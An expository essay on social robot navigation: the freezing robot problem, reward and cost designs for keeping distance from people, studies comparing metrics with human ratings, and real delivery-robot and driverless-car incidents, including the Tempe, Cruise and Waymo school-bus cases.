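In a crowd, a strict limit on danger can rule out every way forward. The robot then stops or makes needless evasive manoeuvres, although a person in its place would get through. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause called this the *freezing robot problem* in 2010.

An obvious possible explanation for why a robot stops is that its predictions of where pedestrians will be become less certain the further ahead it plans. Suppose a planner's estimate of a pedestrian's sideways speed has a standard deviation of 0.3 m per second. Four seconds ahead, the region that contains her with 95% probability is 4.7 m across, wider than a 4 m corridor. Many researchers therefore tried to predict pedestrians more accurately or to cap the uncertainty in the predictions.

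Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that better prediction cannot keep robots from stopping in crowds. He imagines a planner that knows everyone's future path exactly and must fit the robot's path among these fixed ones. As more people enter the same space, their paths fill it, and the planner's penalty for even the best remaining route rises without limit. Uncertainty can only make this worse, because the planner must then allow for each person being anywhere in a larger area.

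The effect appears even in a small crowd. Three people, each 0.5 m wide, walk abreast down a corridor 3 m wide. The gaps between them and beside the walls are about 0.38 m each, too narrow for a robot 0.6 m wide. A planner with perfect predictions finds no way past. But if two people next to each other each move about 20 cm aside to widen the gap between them, the robot fits through with about 10 cm on either side. People routinely make such adjustments for each other. According to Trautman, the planner fails because it is built on the assumption that nobody will react to the robot.

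His proof applies to crowds above a certain density. He accepts that better prediction works below that density, so uncertainty can still freeze a robot in a sparser crowd. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) lists both overcautious predictions and the lack of a model of cooperation as causes of freezing.

The remedy is to predict the robot and the people together. Trautman starts with a separate probability for each possible path of each person and of the robot. He then multiplies the probability of every combination of paths by a factor for each pair of travellers at each moment,

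$$1 - \alpha\, e^{-d^2/2h^2}$$

where d is the distance between them, h sets the safety margin and α sets the strength of the effect. With α at 0.99, two travellers in the same place reduce the probability of that combination to 1% of its former value. At a distance of h the factor is 40%, and at twice that distance it is 87%. Combinations in which everyone bends a little become the most likely ones. The robot takes the next step of its own path in the most likely combination, observes what people do, and recalculates.

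### The cafeteria experiment

Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013) tested this method in a cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology, as reported in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*. They collected 488 runs over about three months. In each run, a robot had to travel 6 m through the lunchtime crowd. The robot was about the size of a human torso and wore a sun hat, because diners had hardly noticed an earlier, smaller version.

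| Planner | Runs | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts each person separately | 126 | 63% |
| Models cooperation, one destination per person | 89 | 28% |
| Models cooperation, several possible destinations | 108 | 19% |

A run counted as unsafe if the robot came within 1 m of a person, neither was making progress toward avoiding the other, and the operator had to stop the robot. The planner that predicted people's movements separately often looked for free space by creeping along the walls, where its steering was not precise enough to avoid collisions.

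Trautman and colleagues describe the best cooperative planner as more than three times as safe as the planner without cooperation. The difference is smaller than that, because the planner without cooperation made a larger share of its runs in dense crowds. With the same mix of densities and its observed failure rate at each density, the cooperative planner would have been unsafe in about 32% of its runs, which is still half the other planner's rate. Above 0.8 people per square metre, where diners stood almost shoulder to shoulder, all five of the cooperative planner's runs were unsafe, as were 15 of the other planner's 16.

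They also tried a simple planner that drove straight toward the goal and slowed or stopped whenever a collision seemed too likely. It was always safe by design, but above 0.55 people per square metre it stopped moving forward and waited for the crowd to thin out. At most densities, the best cooperative planner took only slightly longer than people driving the robot by remote control, who had no unsafe runs.

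Signs warned diners about the robot, and an operator walked within a few metres of it, which probably affected how people behaved.

### Relying on people to move

One objection is that the robot gets through because it relies on people to move out of its way. Kabir and Mysorewala note that planners of this type assume people will cooperate and not act as adversaries. Someone looking at a phone may not see the robot, and someone on crutches may not be able to step aside quickly. One diner in the cafeteria deliberately stayed in front of the robot as it turned on the spot to find a way out.

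Trautman anticipated part of this objection. He rejected a simpler model in which everyone gives way to the robot, because it would make the robot obnoxious and potentially dangerous. In his model, the robot also adjusts its path. If a person keeps coming, that evidence outweighs the robot's expectation that she will yield, and the robot goes round her.

How well this works depends on how much time the robot has to correct a wrong guess. The cafeteria robot drove at up to 0.3 m per second and could stop in half a second. An automated car at 50 km/h covers 7 m in half a second, and with the braking limit in Censi and colleagues' experiment it would need about 28 m to stop. Expecting people to cooperate could therefore be fatal at a crossing, even though it is acceptable in a cafeteria.

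Trautman and colleagues measured safety and the time the robot took, but not how far diners had to move to let it pass. A robot could do well on both measures by making diners walk further.

Other methods depend less on people's cooperation. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicts where the robot would freeze or get in people's way and steers it round that zone. It reports over 80% less freezing in difficult scenarios. The robot in *Look Further* (2026) begins to move aside when a person is still 8 m away. *Finding the Easy Way Through* (Probst, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) still assumes that people will generally cooperate, but directs the robot toward gaps in the crowd early on, which usually makes its path slightly longer. These methods need free space, which a packed corridor may not have.

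Freezing remains a problem. *From Imitation to Alignment* (2026) describes a sidewalk robot that got stuck in a narrow passage between pedestrians and other robots, stopping repeatedly until someone intervened. At a crossing, it waited as long as a pedestrian stayed nearby, although edging forward might have resolved the situation.

Stopping can confuse or obstruct people nearby, although designers often treat it as the safe choice. *Walking with Robots* (2026), a video study of an airport robot, describes it halting directly in front of approaching passengers, when continuing would probably have taken it out of their way. They couldn't tell whether it was waiting for them, and they walked round it on both sides. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) calls stopping on detecting a crowd the industry default, and describes how several robots doing so in a narrow corridor during an evacuation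 become obstacles for people trying to escape. Pulling over to the wall doesn't solve this unless the building has recesses to pull into, so one alternative the paper examines is keeping the robots moving along the wall in the same direction as the crowd.

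## What a collision-free route among people still gets wrong

Avoiding contact is itself a proxy objective. A robot can reach its goal without touching anyone and still pass too close or too fast, come up from behind, drive between two people who are talking, or make others step aside. A robot waiting on a kerb ramp touches nobody, but a wheelchair user can't leave the road until it moves. On the 10 m trip past a person standing at the halfway mark, the robot scores zero collisions whether it leaves a gap of 5 cm or 1 m.

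*Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023; final version in *ACM Transactions on Human-Robot Interaction*, 2025) proposes what a robot should do beyond avoiding collisions. It defines a socially navigating robot as one that reaches its goals while adapting its behaviour so that the experience of those around it gets no worse, or even improves. It lists eight principles: safety, comfort, legibility (others can tell what the robot is about to do), politeness, following social norms, understanding others, taking the initiative, and fitting the context.

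The paper treats the first seven principles as extra objectives and the eighth as what sets their weights. For example, a hospital robot bringing an emergency drug to a doctor may put arriving ahead of politeness. A designer who adopts the principles therefore still has to choose the weights and find something measurable to stand for each principle.

### Personal space as a cost

Distance is the easiest of these to measure. In 1966 the anthropologist Edward Hall described how people keep different distances for different kinds of contact. The intimate zone reaches about 0.45 m from a person and the personal zone about 1.2 m, with social and public zones beyond. Hall based these figures mostly on middle-class adults in the north-eastern United States.

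Planners turn the zones into penalties on the map. In her 2010 thesis, Rachel Kirby gave each walking person a surrounding penalty that falls with distance. It extends further in front than behind, and further still the faster the person walks. A robot that minimises this penalty tends to pass behind a walker instead of cutting in front. In 2007, Emrah Akin Sisbot and colleagues had added a visibility penalty, which is high where a person can't see the robot, such as behind their back. The two can conflict, because the space behind a walker has a low penalty in Kirby's method and a high one in Sisbot's.

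A recent formula shows how such a cost works. Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon (2026), in *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling*, add up four bell curves, one for each of Hall's zones. At a distance d from the centre of a person, the cost is

$$\phi(d) = \sum_k A_k \exp\left(-\frac{(d-\mu_k)^2}{2\sigma_k^2}\right)$$

where μ is the distance at which a zone's curve peaks, σ is its width and A its height. The heights are 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 from the innermost zone outward, the peaks are at 0, 0.45, 1.0 and 2.6 m, and the widths are 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 m.

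Suppose the person on the 10 m trip is 0.5 m wide. The robot, which has a radius of 0.3 m, leaves a gap of 5 cm if its centre passes 0.6 m from the person's, and 65 cm if it passes at 1.2 m.

| Distance between centres | Intimate | Personal | Social | Public | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 m | 0.006 | 0.265 | 0.109 | 0.004 | 0.38 |
| 1.2 m | 0.000 | 0.013 | 0.138 | 0.015 | 0.17 |

The closer pass gets a little over twice the penalty. Penalties from several people add up, which also discourages the robot from cutting through groups. If two people stand 2 m apart, the penalty halfway between them is 0.43, higher than for passing one person with 5 cm to spare. But the formula uses only positions, so two strangers waiting for a lift produce the same penalty as two friends in conversation. Francis and colleagues point out that a robot has to know which pair it is facing to pass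 politely.

### Rewards for keeping a distance

Many learning robots use a much cruder version of personal space. JESSI's reward penalises closeness only within 0.2 m of a person, and HEIGHT's only within 0.25 m. Both distances are well inside Hall's intimate zone, and under either reward a robot can pass someone at 0.3 m without a penalty for closeness.

Soualhi and colleagues designed their formula to replace such thresholds. During training, the software adds up the costs of everyone within 5 m of the robot, rescales each point to lie between 0 and 1, and takes a weighted average, C. At each step the robot then receives

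$$r = -15\,(C_{\text{now}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

They trained two existing navigation policies with this reward, in a simulator with 15 moving people, and compared the reward with two earlier ones and with no social reward. The table gives the results for one of the policies, AttnGraph, when the people were crossing a circle. Each figure averages three training runs, tested on 100 trips.

| Social reward | Reached the goal | Closest approach, on average | Share of time within 0.45 m of someone |
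|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 0.48 m | 11.1% |
| Based on distance | 81% | 0.53 m | 8.8% |
| Based on relative speed | 86% | 0.55 m | 7.3% |
| Based on Hall's zones | 87% | 0.65 m | 6.6% |

The reward based on Hall's zones also produced the largest minimum distance between the robot and people for the other policy, MultiSoc, and for both policies in a corridor. The robot still hit someone in 10% to 23% of trips with this reward, depending on the policy and the setting.

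The reason for the improvement is less clear, because this reward largely cancels out over a trip, like the progress rewards discussed earlier. The robot loses points as it approaches someone but gets nearly all of them back once it has passed, so giving people more room adds little to its total reward. The improvement may come mainly from the feedback the reward gives during training, in which case longer training could reduce it.

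The averaging also blurs the zones. A point 5 m from the robot still counts about a third as much as the point under it, so C depends more on how crowded the area is than on how close the nearest person is.

Soualhi and colleagues also tried a cost field aligned with each person's walking direction, following Kirby, but it did worse. AttnGraph spent 11.7% of its time within 0.45 m of someone, about the same as with no social reward. With both fields, intrusions were about as common in front of people as behind them, so the directional field did not teach the policy to avoid either side. Soualhi and colleagues suggest that its penalties changed too abruptly when a simulated person turned for the policy to learn from them.

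Nobody rated the robot's behaviour in these tests. The closeness scores measure nearly the same thing as the reward, so they show that the robot kept further away but not that people would have felt more comfortable. The 0.45 m limit, labelled "personal" in the paper, is the edge of Hall's intimate zone. Soualhi and colleagues plan to study human preferences and run tests on a real robot.

### Who walked into whom

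Distance alone also ignores who caused a close encounter. Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs*, wrote a norm about this into the reward for a policy called CALF, which drives from a laser scanner at ankle height. The robot should stop for people in its way, so the reward defines a *yield zone*, a 90-degree sector reaching 1.5 m ahead of the robot. If the nearest person in the zone is at distance d, the urgency is

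$$u = \frac{1.5 - d}{1.5}$$

The robot receives a reward of 0.1u per step when it moves at 0.1 m per second or less, and a penalty of 0.1u times its speed when it moves faster. With someone 0.75 m ahead, u is 0.5, so the robot gains 0.05 per step if it stops and loses 0.05 per step if it drives at 1 m per second.

The reward also penalises two kinds of collision differently. It deducts 50 points for an *active* collision, in which the robot was moving faster than 0.1 m per second and the person was in the yield zone. It deducts 3.5 points for any other contact with a person, called *passive*, because the robot may have had no chance to avoid it.

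The distinction is sensible, since a robot that has stopped for someone shouldn't bear the full penalty if she walks into it. But it also reduces the penalty for some collisions the robot causes. If a robot drives forward into someone standing 50 degrees to one side of its heading, the collision counts as passive at any speed, because she is outside the sector. A passive collision is penalised less than running out of time (9 points) or hitting a wall (30 points), so a robot squeezed between a wall and that person loses far fewer points by hitting the person.

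The robot can also gain reward by waiting. If it stops 0.75 m in front of someone who stays put, it gains a net 0.03 per step after the 0.02 penalty for taking time. Ignoring discounting, that adds up to 15 points over a full run of 500 steps, more than the penalty for running out of time.

The trained policy did not exploit this. In simulated layouts absent from its training, it reached the goal in 95.1% of runs and ran out of time in 0.7%. Passive collisions ended 0.9% of runs. Active collisions, which in the results also include hitting walls and furniture, ended 3.3%. The policy stopped in 32.4% of the steps in which someone was in the yield zone.

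The comparison includes no version of CALF trained without the yield term, so it is hard to tell how much of this behaviour comes from the reward. When the same network was trained on the same reward with two other learning methods, it yielded in only 14.8% and 5.2% of those steps. Including a norm in the reward therefore does not guarantee that the robot will follow it.

A robot can also raise its yielding score by getting stuck. A conventional planner scored 64.5%, twice CALF's score, but ran out of time in 20.1% of runs. Vaglio and colleagues suggest that part of its score came from freezing near people. Freezing is a weaker explanation for the 63.0% scored by TAGD, an earlier learned policy that ran out of time in only 3.1% of runs.

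### How people rated five controllers

Simulated people can't report annoyance, so some researchers test robots with real people. Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, ran the same study with 80 participants in Michigan and Toulouse. Pairs of participants carried blocks between tables around a 3.5 by 3.5 m floor while a robot drove back and forth across it. Each pair did this five times, and the robot predicted people's movements in a different way each time. The terms in the robot's objective for distance to its goal, personal space and the edge of the floor stayed the same.

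The study measured how the robot's driving affected other people, which Trautman's cafeteria experiment had not. The researchers recorded how many destinations the robot and the participants each reached per second, and how far each turned away from the direct line. When the robot was more efficient, the participants were often less efficient and less comfortable. Planners like Trautman's rely on people to return the robot's cooperation, but the participants often failed to do so.

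*Bi3* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a public dataset of the recordings from 74 participants. After each trial, participants rated the robot on words such as "scary", "awkward" and "dangerous". The table shows average discomfort, on a scale from 1 to 9, for the 57 participants whose answers are in the dataset.

| How the robot predicted people's movement | Michigan, 17 people | Toulouse, 40 people |
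|---|---|---|
| Not at all: it ignored people | 2.79 | 3.12 |
| They stand still | 2.73 | 2.42 |
| They keep their present speed and direction | 2.87 | 2.35 |
| They cooperate with the robot (CoHAN) | 2.95 | 3.20 |
| A neural network trained on pedestrian recordings | 3.00 | 2.28 |

The last three controllers scored similarly on measures of distance, speed, acceleration and directness. Yet people in Toulouse were clearly less comfortable with the cooperative one, which they rated 3.25 for "dangerous", against 1.85 for the neural network. A designer who compared only the motion measures would have had little reason to prefer either. People complained that the robot came too close or didn't respond to them, and one wrote that it "ended up staying in annoying places".

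The neural network caused the least discomfort in Toulouse and the most in Michigan. The Michigan averages came from only 17 people and are so close together that their order could easily be due to chance. The sites also differed in robot as well as culture. The Toulouse robot weighed 227 kg and the Michigan robot 24.5 kg, and Stratton and colleagues acknowledge that the data can't be used to separate the effect of the robot from that of the place. The robots moved at 0.3 m per second or less, so the ratings are weak evidence about faster robots.

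### Whether the measures predict people's ratings

Researchers can't run a study with dozens of people for every change to a robot's software, so they rely on measures a computer can calculate. Common ones are the smallest distance to a person, the share of time spent inside each of Hall's zones, the time left before a collision if nobody changes course, and how much the robot turns in total. Two recent studies tested such measures against people's judgements.

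Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025), in *Metrics vs Surveys*, recorded 24 runs of a real robot among people, three in each of eight situations, such as passing in a corridor or meeting someone at a blind corner. Seventy people then watched overhead animations of the runs and rated how unobtrusive, friendly, smooth and far-sighted the robot was. Of eleven measures, the smallest distance to people and the time spent in Hall's zones were among the best matches for the ratings. "Social work", a more elaborate measure that combines distances and speeds, matched no single rating well. Total turning did not capture smoothness, although the researchers had expected it to.

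They also sorted the runs into two groups, once by people's ratings and once by the measures. On a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means agreement no better than chance, the grouping using all eleven measures scored −0.04. The best subset scored 0.54, but they found it by trying all 2,047 possible subsets on the same 24 runs, so some of that agreement is probably luck.

In a larger second study, *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking* (2025), Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues collected 4,402 ratings from 22 people, mostly of simulated runs. They compared the ratings with 16 standard measures and with the output of a neural network they had trained on such ratings. A correlation of 1 or −1 would be a perfect match.

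| Measure | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 0.37 |
| Collisions with people | −0.39 |
| Largest number of people within 0.4 m | −0.42 |
| Largest number of people within 0.8 m | −0.25 |
| Smallest distance to a person | 0.01 |
| Directness of the path | 0.11 |
| Trained network | 0.80 |

The figure for smallest distance is misleading because this kind of correlation measures only straight-line relationships, and an extra 20 cm probably matters a great deal at arm's length and hardly at all across a room. The rank correlation is 0.40. Directness is weak by either method, and path length also did poorly in Trepella and colleagues' study. This weakens the case for using success weighted by path length as a guide to how people judge a robot, since half of the formula rewards directness.

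The trained network does much better, but it predicts the preferences of a selected group. Of 34 people who answered all the control questions, the researchers dropped eight for contradicting themselves and six for differing too much from the average. The second rule removes careless answers, but it could also remove someone who sincerely wants more room than most people.

In both studies, the raters watched from above on a screen. Trepella and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out what it is like to share a room with the robot. Seen as moving shapes, a 227 kg robot and a 24.5 kg one would look much the same.

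### The case for written norms

People can read hand-written norms and argue about them, which gives these norms a practical advantage over a network's score. The flaws in the yield reward are visible because Vaglio and colleagues published its sector, threshold and penalties. If a hospital's patients complain that the robot passes too close, an engineer can widen a zone on the cost map that afternoon. The engineer would have to retrain a learned policy, though training took less than three hours in Soualhi and colleagues' simulator.

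The right distance to keep from people depends on where the robot is and what it is doing. Francis and colleagues note that a robot in a narrow corridor may reasonably come closer to people than one in an open hall, and that a delivery robot should arguably keep further away than a guide. A robot handing someone a parcel has to enter that person's personal space. Some norms, such as whether to pass on the left or the right, have no best value, so the robot has to follow local custom.

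A designer can write exceptions for the cases she foresees, or make the score depend on the situation. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues did the latter, using a language model to turn a description of the task into ratings of urgency, risk and other qualities, which they fed into their network. When the robot was looking for a fire extinguisher, the network gave very low scores to slow driving and penalised close passes less. When it was carrying samples of a deadly virus, the network gave lower scores to fast driving and close passes. But across the test runs, removing any one group of these ratings barely changed the network's error, from 0.160 to at most 0.165 on a scale of 0 to 1.

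People in the same place also differ in how much distance they prefer. *SINRL* (Tretter, Flögel and colleagues, 2025) gave each simulated person a preferred distance that the robot can't observe, so the policy has to adapt to how each one behaves. This avoids a single fixed radius, but the designer still has to decide how a simulated person shows discomfort, and real people may show it differently or not at all.

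Any fixed distance can also become a new proxy. A robot scored on the time it spends within 0.45 m of people can pass everyone at 0.46 m and get a perfect score. If the score is a share of the trip, the robot can also improve it by taking longer, without giving anyone more room. One second inside the limit is 10% of a 10-second trip, but only 5% if the robot wanders for another 10 seconds. In Soualhi and colleagues' circle test, trips got about 4% longer with the new reward, which is far too little to explain the share's drop from 11.1% to 6.6%. They also reported the closest approach and the travel time, which makes such false improvements easy to spot.

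## What accidents with delivery robots and automated cars show

Delivery robots and automated cars have now travelled far enough in public for their accidents to provide evidence about the argument so far. Investigators can often establish what a vehicle sensed and did, but outsiders usually have to infer what it was optimising, because companies seldom publish their cost functions.

### Waiting on the ramp, and people who step aside

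In October 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, was crossing a busy road when she found a Starship Technologies delivery robot stopped on the kerb ramp ahead of her. She later wrote in CityLab that it stayed there as the lights changed, leaving her in the road. The university suspended the trial of the robots.

The robot may have been doing what its designers intended. If an objective counts only distance and time, the ramp is a good place to wait because it is the closest point to the other side. Waiting a metre to one side would add a second or two to the trip. This is an inference, because the public accounts don't include the rule that picked the waiting place, and a robot that had failed to recognise a wheelchair or had broken down would have stood in the same spot.

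Milder versions of the same complaint are common in Chicago, where two companies, Coco and Serve, run delivery robots under a city trial. In CBS News' *Chicago Ald. Daniel La Spata seeks feedback about rolling delivery robots*, Josh Robertson, who started a petition to pause the trial, said that when a robot approached with its headlights on, "we instinctively got out of its way". Another resident told MyJoyOnline that people frequently have to step into the street. ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026) shows several robots blocking a pavement, filmed by a runner in September 2026.

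Experiences differ, though. CBS News' *Chicago delivery robot pilot program expansion opposed by majority* reports that one resident praised the robots for stopping and moving out of people's way. In Tu's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?*, the official in charge in Santa Monica, where Coco runs 50 to 100 robots, said complaints were infrequent.

These complaints illustrate an omitted concern better than most of the accidents do. A robot that keeps going while people step aside arrives sooner and records no collision. Some operators may well reward their robots for giving way, but in their safety figures they report miles, deliveries and collisions, not how many people had to move. Chicago's transport department set a broader test by asking whether the robots could replace vehicle trips "without inconveniencing other sidewalk users".

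### Two bus shelters and a red light

In March 2026, a Serve delivery robot shattered a glass bus shelter in Chicago, and a Coco robot shattered another two days later. The Spokesman-Review's *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters* describes security footage of the Serve robot rolling directly into a side panel. City officials confirmed that the robots had struck the glass first. Both companies promised a review, but neither gave a cause at the time.

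The footage suggests that the distance objective didn't cause the collision. A robot shortening its route would clip the end of a panel, but this one drove into the face of it. A perception failure is likely, because clear glass is hard for cameras and laser scanners to detect. However, an accurate map could have included the bus shelter, since it doesn't move. The map may have lacked the shelter, or the robot may have misjudged its own position.

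Starship has been more forthcoming about a collision in Tallinn on 26 October 2026. At about 6 p.m., one of its robots, operating for the delivery company Bolt, entered a pedestrian crossing on a red light. A bus driver braked sharply, but the bus still hit the robot and pushed it along the road. Up to nine passengers were hurt when they fell, according to the city's transport company (ERR News, *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*).

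Accounts of what the robot did next conflict. Wilkins (2026), in *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*, wrote that it reportedly continued on its delivery route. Pepe Aaviksoo, Starship's head of operations, disputed that it had fled. In ERR News' *Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety*, he said the robot contacted office staff, whose task was to move it off the road, and stayed at the scene for about ten minutes.

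Aaviksoo mainly blamed the robot's perception. According to El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene*, he said that darkness and a lit billboard behind the signals may have confused the system, that the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up from the robot's position, and that its light sensor had not worked properly. He added that the robot may have decided to cross partly because no vehicles were approaching it. This could mean that the software weighs the signal against the traffic it can see, instead of always stopping at a red light. It could equally mean that the robot misread the light as green and that a second check, for traffic, also failed.

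The injuries also show a weakness in collision penalties. The nine passengers fell because the bus braked, and the robot touched none of them, so a penalty for hitting people would not have applied.

Starship removed the junction from its delivery routes while it investigated, according to *Робот Starship попал в аварию и «сбежал» с места ДТП* (2026). The transport company filed a police report.

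### Mileage claims and city restrictions

After the Tallinn collision, Aaviksoo said Starship's robots had made 11 million autonomous deliveries over 24 million km, figures reported in Rhein-Zeitung's *Lieferroboter baut Unfall mit Bus und fährt weiter* (2026). He also said they had crossed this junction successfully more than 4,000 times. That figure would be more informative if it separated crossings on green from those on red, because a robot can also cross successfully on red when the road is empty.

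Coco called its shelter collision the first of its kind in more than a million miles. One collision is too few to establish a rate. Under the usual statistical assumptions, it is compatible with anything from one per 180,000 miles to one per 40 million. Engadget's *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think* reports that Coco used to have remote drivers steer its robots the whole way, so some of those miles may be weak evidence of how safe the present software is.

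In Chicago, Coco and Serve logged nearly 30,000 miles in 2025 and reported a handful of incidents. One man said he tripped over a Serve robot while running for a bus and needed stitches. Elsewhere, Engadget reports that a cyclist in New Jersey broke his shoulder when a robot hit his bike, and a 73-year-old woman in Arizona is suing Starship. Wilkins writes that she alleges a robot knocked her down and rammed her repeatedly as she tried to get up. Neither account establishes what caused the collision.

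Cities have mostly responded by limiting where delivery robots may go. Toronto has barred them from its pavements since 2021, and San Francisco confines them to less busy areas. In Chicago, Alderman Daniel La Spata blocked further expansion in his ward after a survey in which nearly 84% of more than 750 respondents strongly opposed sharing pavements with the robots. People chose whether to answer, so the survey probably overstates the opposition. Chicago's trial of the robots ends in May 2027 unless the city council acts.

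Glendale, California, considered a temporary ban but in September 2026 adopted a one-year trial with two operators and 30 robots each. Butcher reports in *Privacy Issues and Flock Cameras* that the city can cancel the agreements with 30 days' notice. Tu reports that West Hollywood fines operators when their robots obstruct disabled access or leave their permitted area, and spends the money on making pavements more accessible. The fines give operators a financial reason to account for these violations in the robots' objective, although the city never sees that objective.

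David Rodriguez, a co-founder of the operator Robot.com, told Tu that robots don't belong on a pavement too narrow for them to pass a wheelchair. He declined to give a minimum width, which a planner would need to apply the rule.

### Tempe: one second without braking

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car in automated mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or another object, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a marked crossing.

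The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact. To prevent violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms, Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. If maximum braking could no longer prevent the collision after the delay, the car would sound an alert and slow gradually rather than brake hard to soften the impact.

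The car was travelling at about 69 km/h when the delay began and hit her at about 63 km/h. Braking at the system's limit of 7 m/s² over the remaining 22 m would have reduced the impact speed to about 28 km/h, or somewhat more in practice because brakes take time to build up force.

The delay took the drawbacks of false alarms into account. The second rule ignored how hard the car would hit someone it could not avoid, and chance constraints also ignore the severity of a collision.

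Even so, the NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and it criticised Uber's safety management. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The objective was not the main cause, and neither braking rule would have applied if the software had tracked Herzberg properly. Uber later removed the delay and let the car brake to reduce the severity of a crash.

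### San Francisco: pulling over after a crash

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 6 m.

Cruise explained the second movement in a recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. The software had misclassified the impact as a side collision and attempted to move the car out of traffic. Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise's lawyers, found that a camera had captured the woman's legs but the software had failed to track her.

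The immediate cause was therefore a failure of perception. The rule was sensible in other circumstances, since a stationary car in a traffic lane is a hazard, but it let the car move off when the software had lost track of a person the car had just hit. A designer who gave enough weight to that uncertainty would have kept the car still, and Cruise's recall made its cars stay still after similar crashes. California suspended the company's driverless permits in the month of the crash, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

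### School buses: two rules in the wrong order

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for one and then drove around the front of it, near children who were getting off. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation in October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles in July and were adding about two million a week, so the regulator reasoned that similar incidents had probably happened before.

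NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The cars had a feature to stop them from impeding priority vehicles, including school buses. An August 2025 software release changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the path. By 17 November, Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected cars so that clearing the path no longer took priority over staying stopped for a bus with its signals on. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

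Waymo's objective included both stopping for school buses and not blocking traffic, but ranked the wrong one higher. The priority feature addressed a real problem, since blocking traffic does harm people. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) describes how Waymo's cars froze and blocked other drivers in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power failure put out the traffic lights. The feature had been in the software before August without causing cars to fail to stop for school buses. A change to prediction exposed the bad ranking, much as a larger network exposed the flaw in the reward for average speed.

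The violations continued after the recall. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that Austin's school district had documented 23 by late January 2026, some of them after the update. The district had asked Waymo to stay off the roads while children were travelling to and from school. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked Waymo whether it had complied or planned to.

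At least one later violation had a different immediate cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five cars with human drivers passed the same bus during that stop, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). These findings are preliminary and don't explain why the car needed remote help.

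NHTSA is still examining whether Waymo's update fixed its cars' school bus safety violations. On 9 November 2026 the agency opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles because most of the violations came after Waymo had reported the update complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March. It has also said that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers.

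A second investigation concerns speed. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the car had braked from about 27 km/h to under 10 km/h before contact, and that an attentive human driver, according to its model, would have hit her at about 23 km/h. The comparison puts the human driver in the same situation, so it doesn't address whether the car should have approached more slowly. If the car braked evenly, it would have stopped within the same distance from a starting speed of 25 km/h. NHTSA is investigating how Waymo intends its cars to behave near schools, which is a question about the cars' objective.

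Other Waymo recalls seem to have more to do with perception or mapping. NHTSA reports that the software could let a car enter a closed motorway construction zone at speed, and the planned remedy is to detect and avoid such zones. Another fault let cars slow down and then drive into standing water. According to NHTSA, the interim remedy was to update the maps and restrict driving in bad weather.

### A fastest route toward a fire

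Navigation apps for human drivers have a simpler form of the same problem. In December 2017 the Skirball fire in Los Angeles closed part of a major motorway. The Los Angeles Times reported that police asked drivers to avoid navigation apps because the apps were directing them onto open streets in neighbourhoods that were on fire.

Such a service estimates travel times partly from the movement of phones on the road. An evacuated street has no traffic, so it can look like a fast detour. Suppose the motorway route is 5 km at 10 km/h and the side streets are 7 km at 40 km/h. The estimated time is 30 minutes by motorway and about 10 by the side streets, and neither estimate takes the fire into account.

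Part of the error came from an out-of-date map, which still included streets that police had closed. A prompt update would have removed them from the route search. The map was accurate for streets that were still open as the fire approached, but the objective did not account for the danger there.

In 2022 Philip Paxson died in Hickory, North Carolina, after driving off a bridge that had collapsed nine years earlier. His family alleges in a lawsuit that Google Maps directed him over it. If so, the map was wrong, and even a planner whose objective gave safety a lot of weight would have made the same mistake with the same data.

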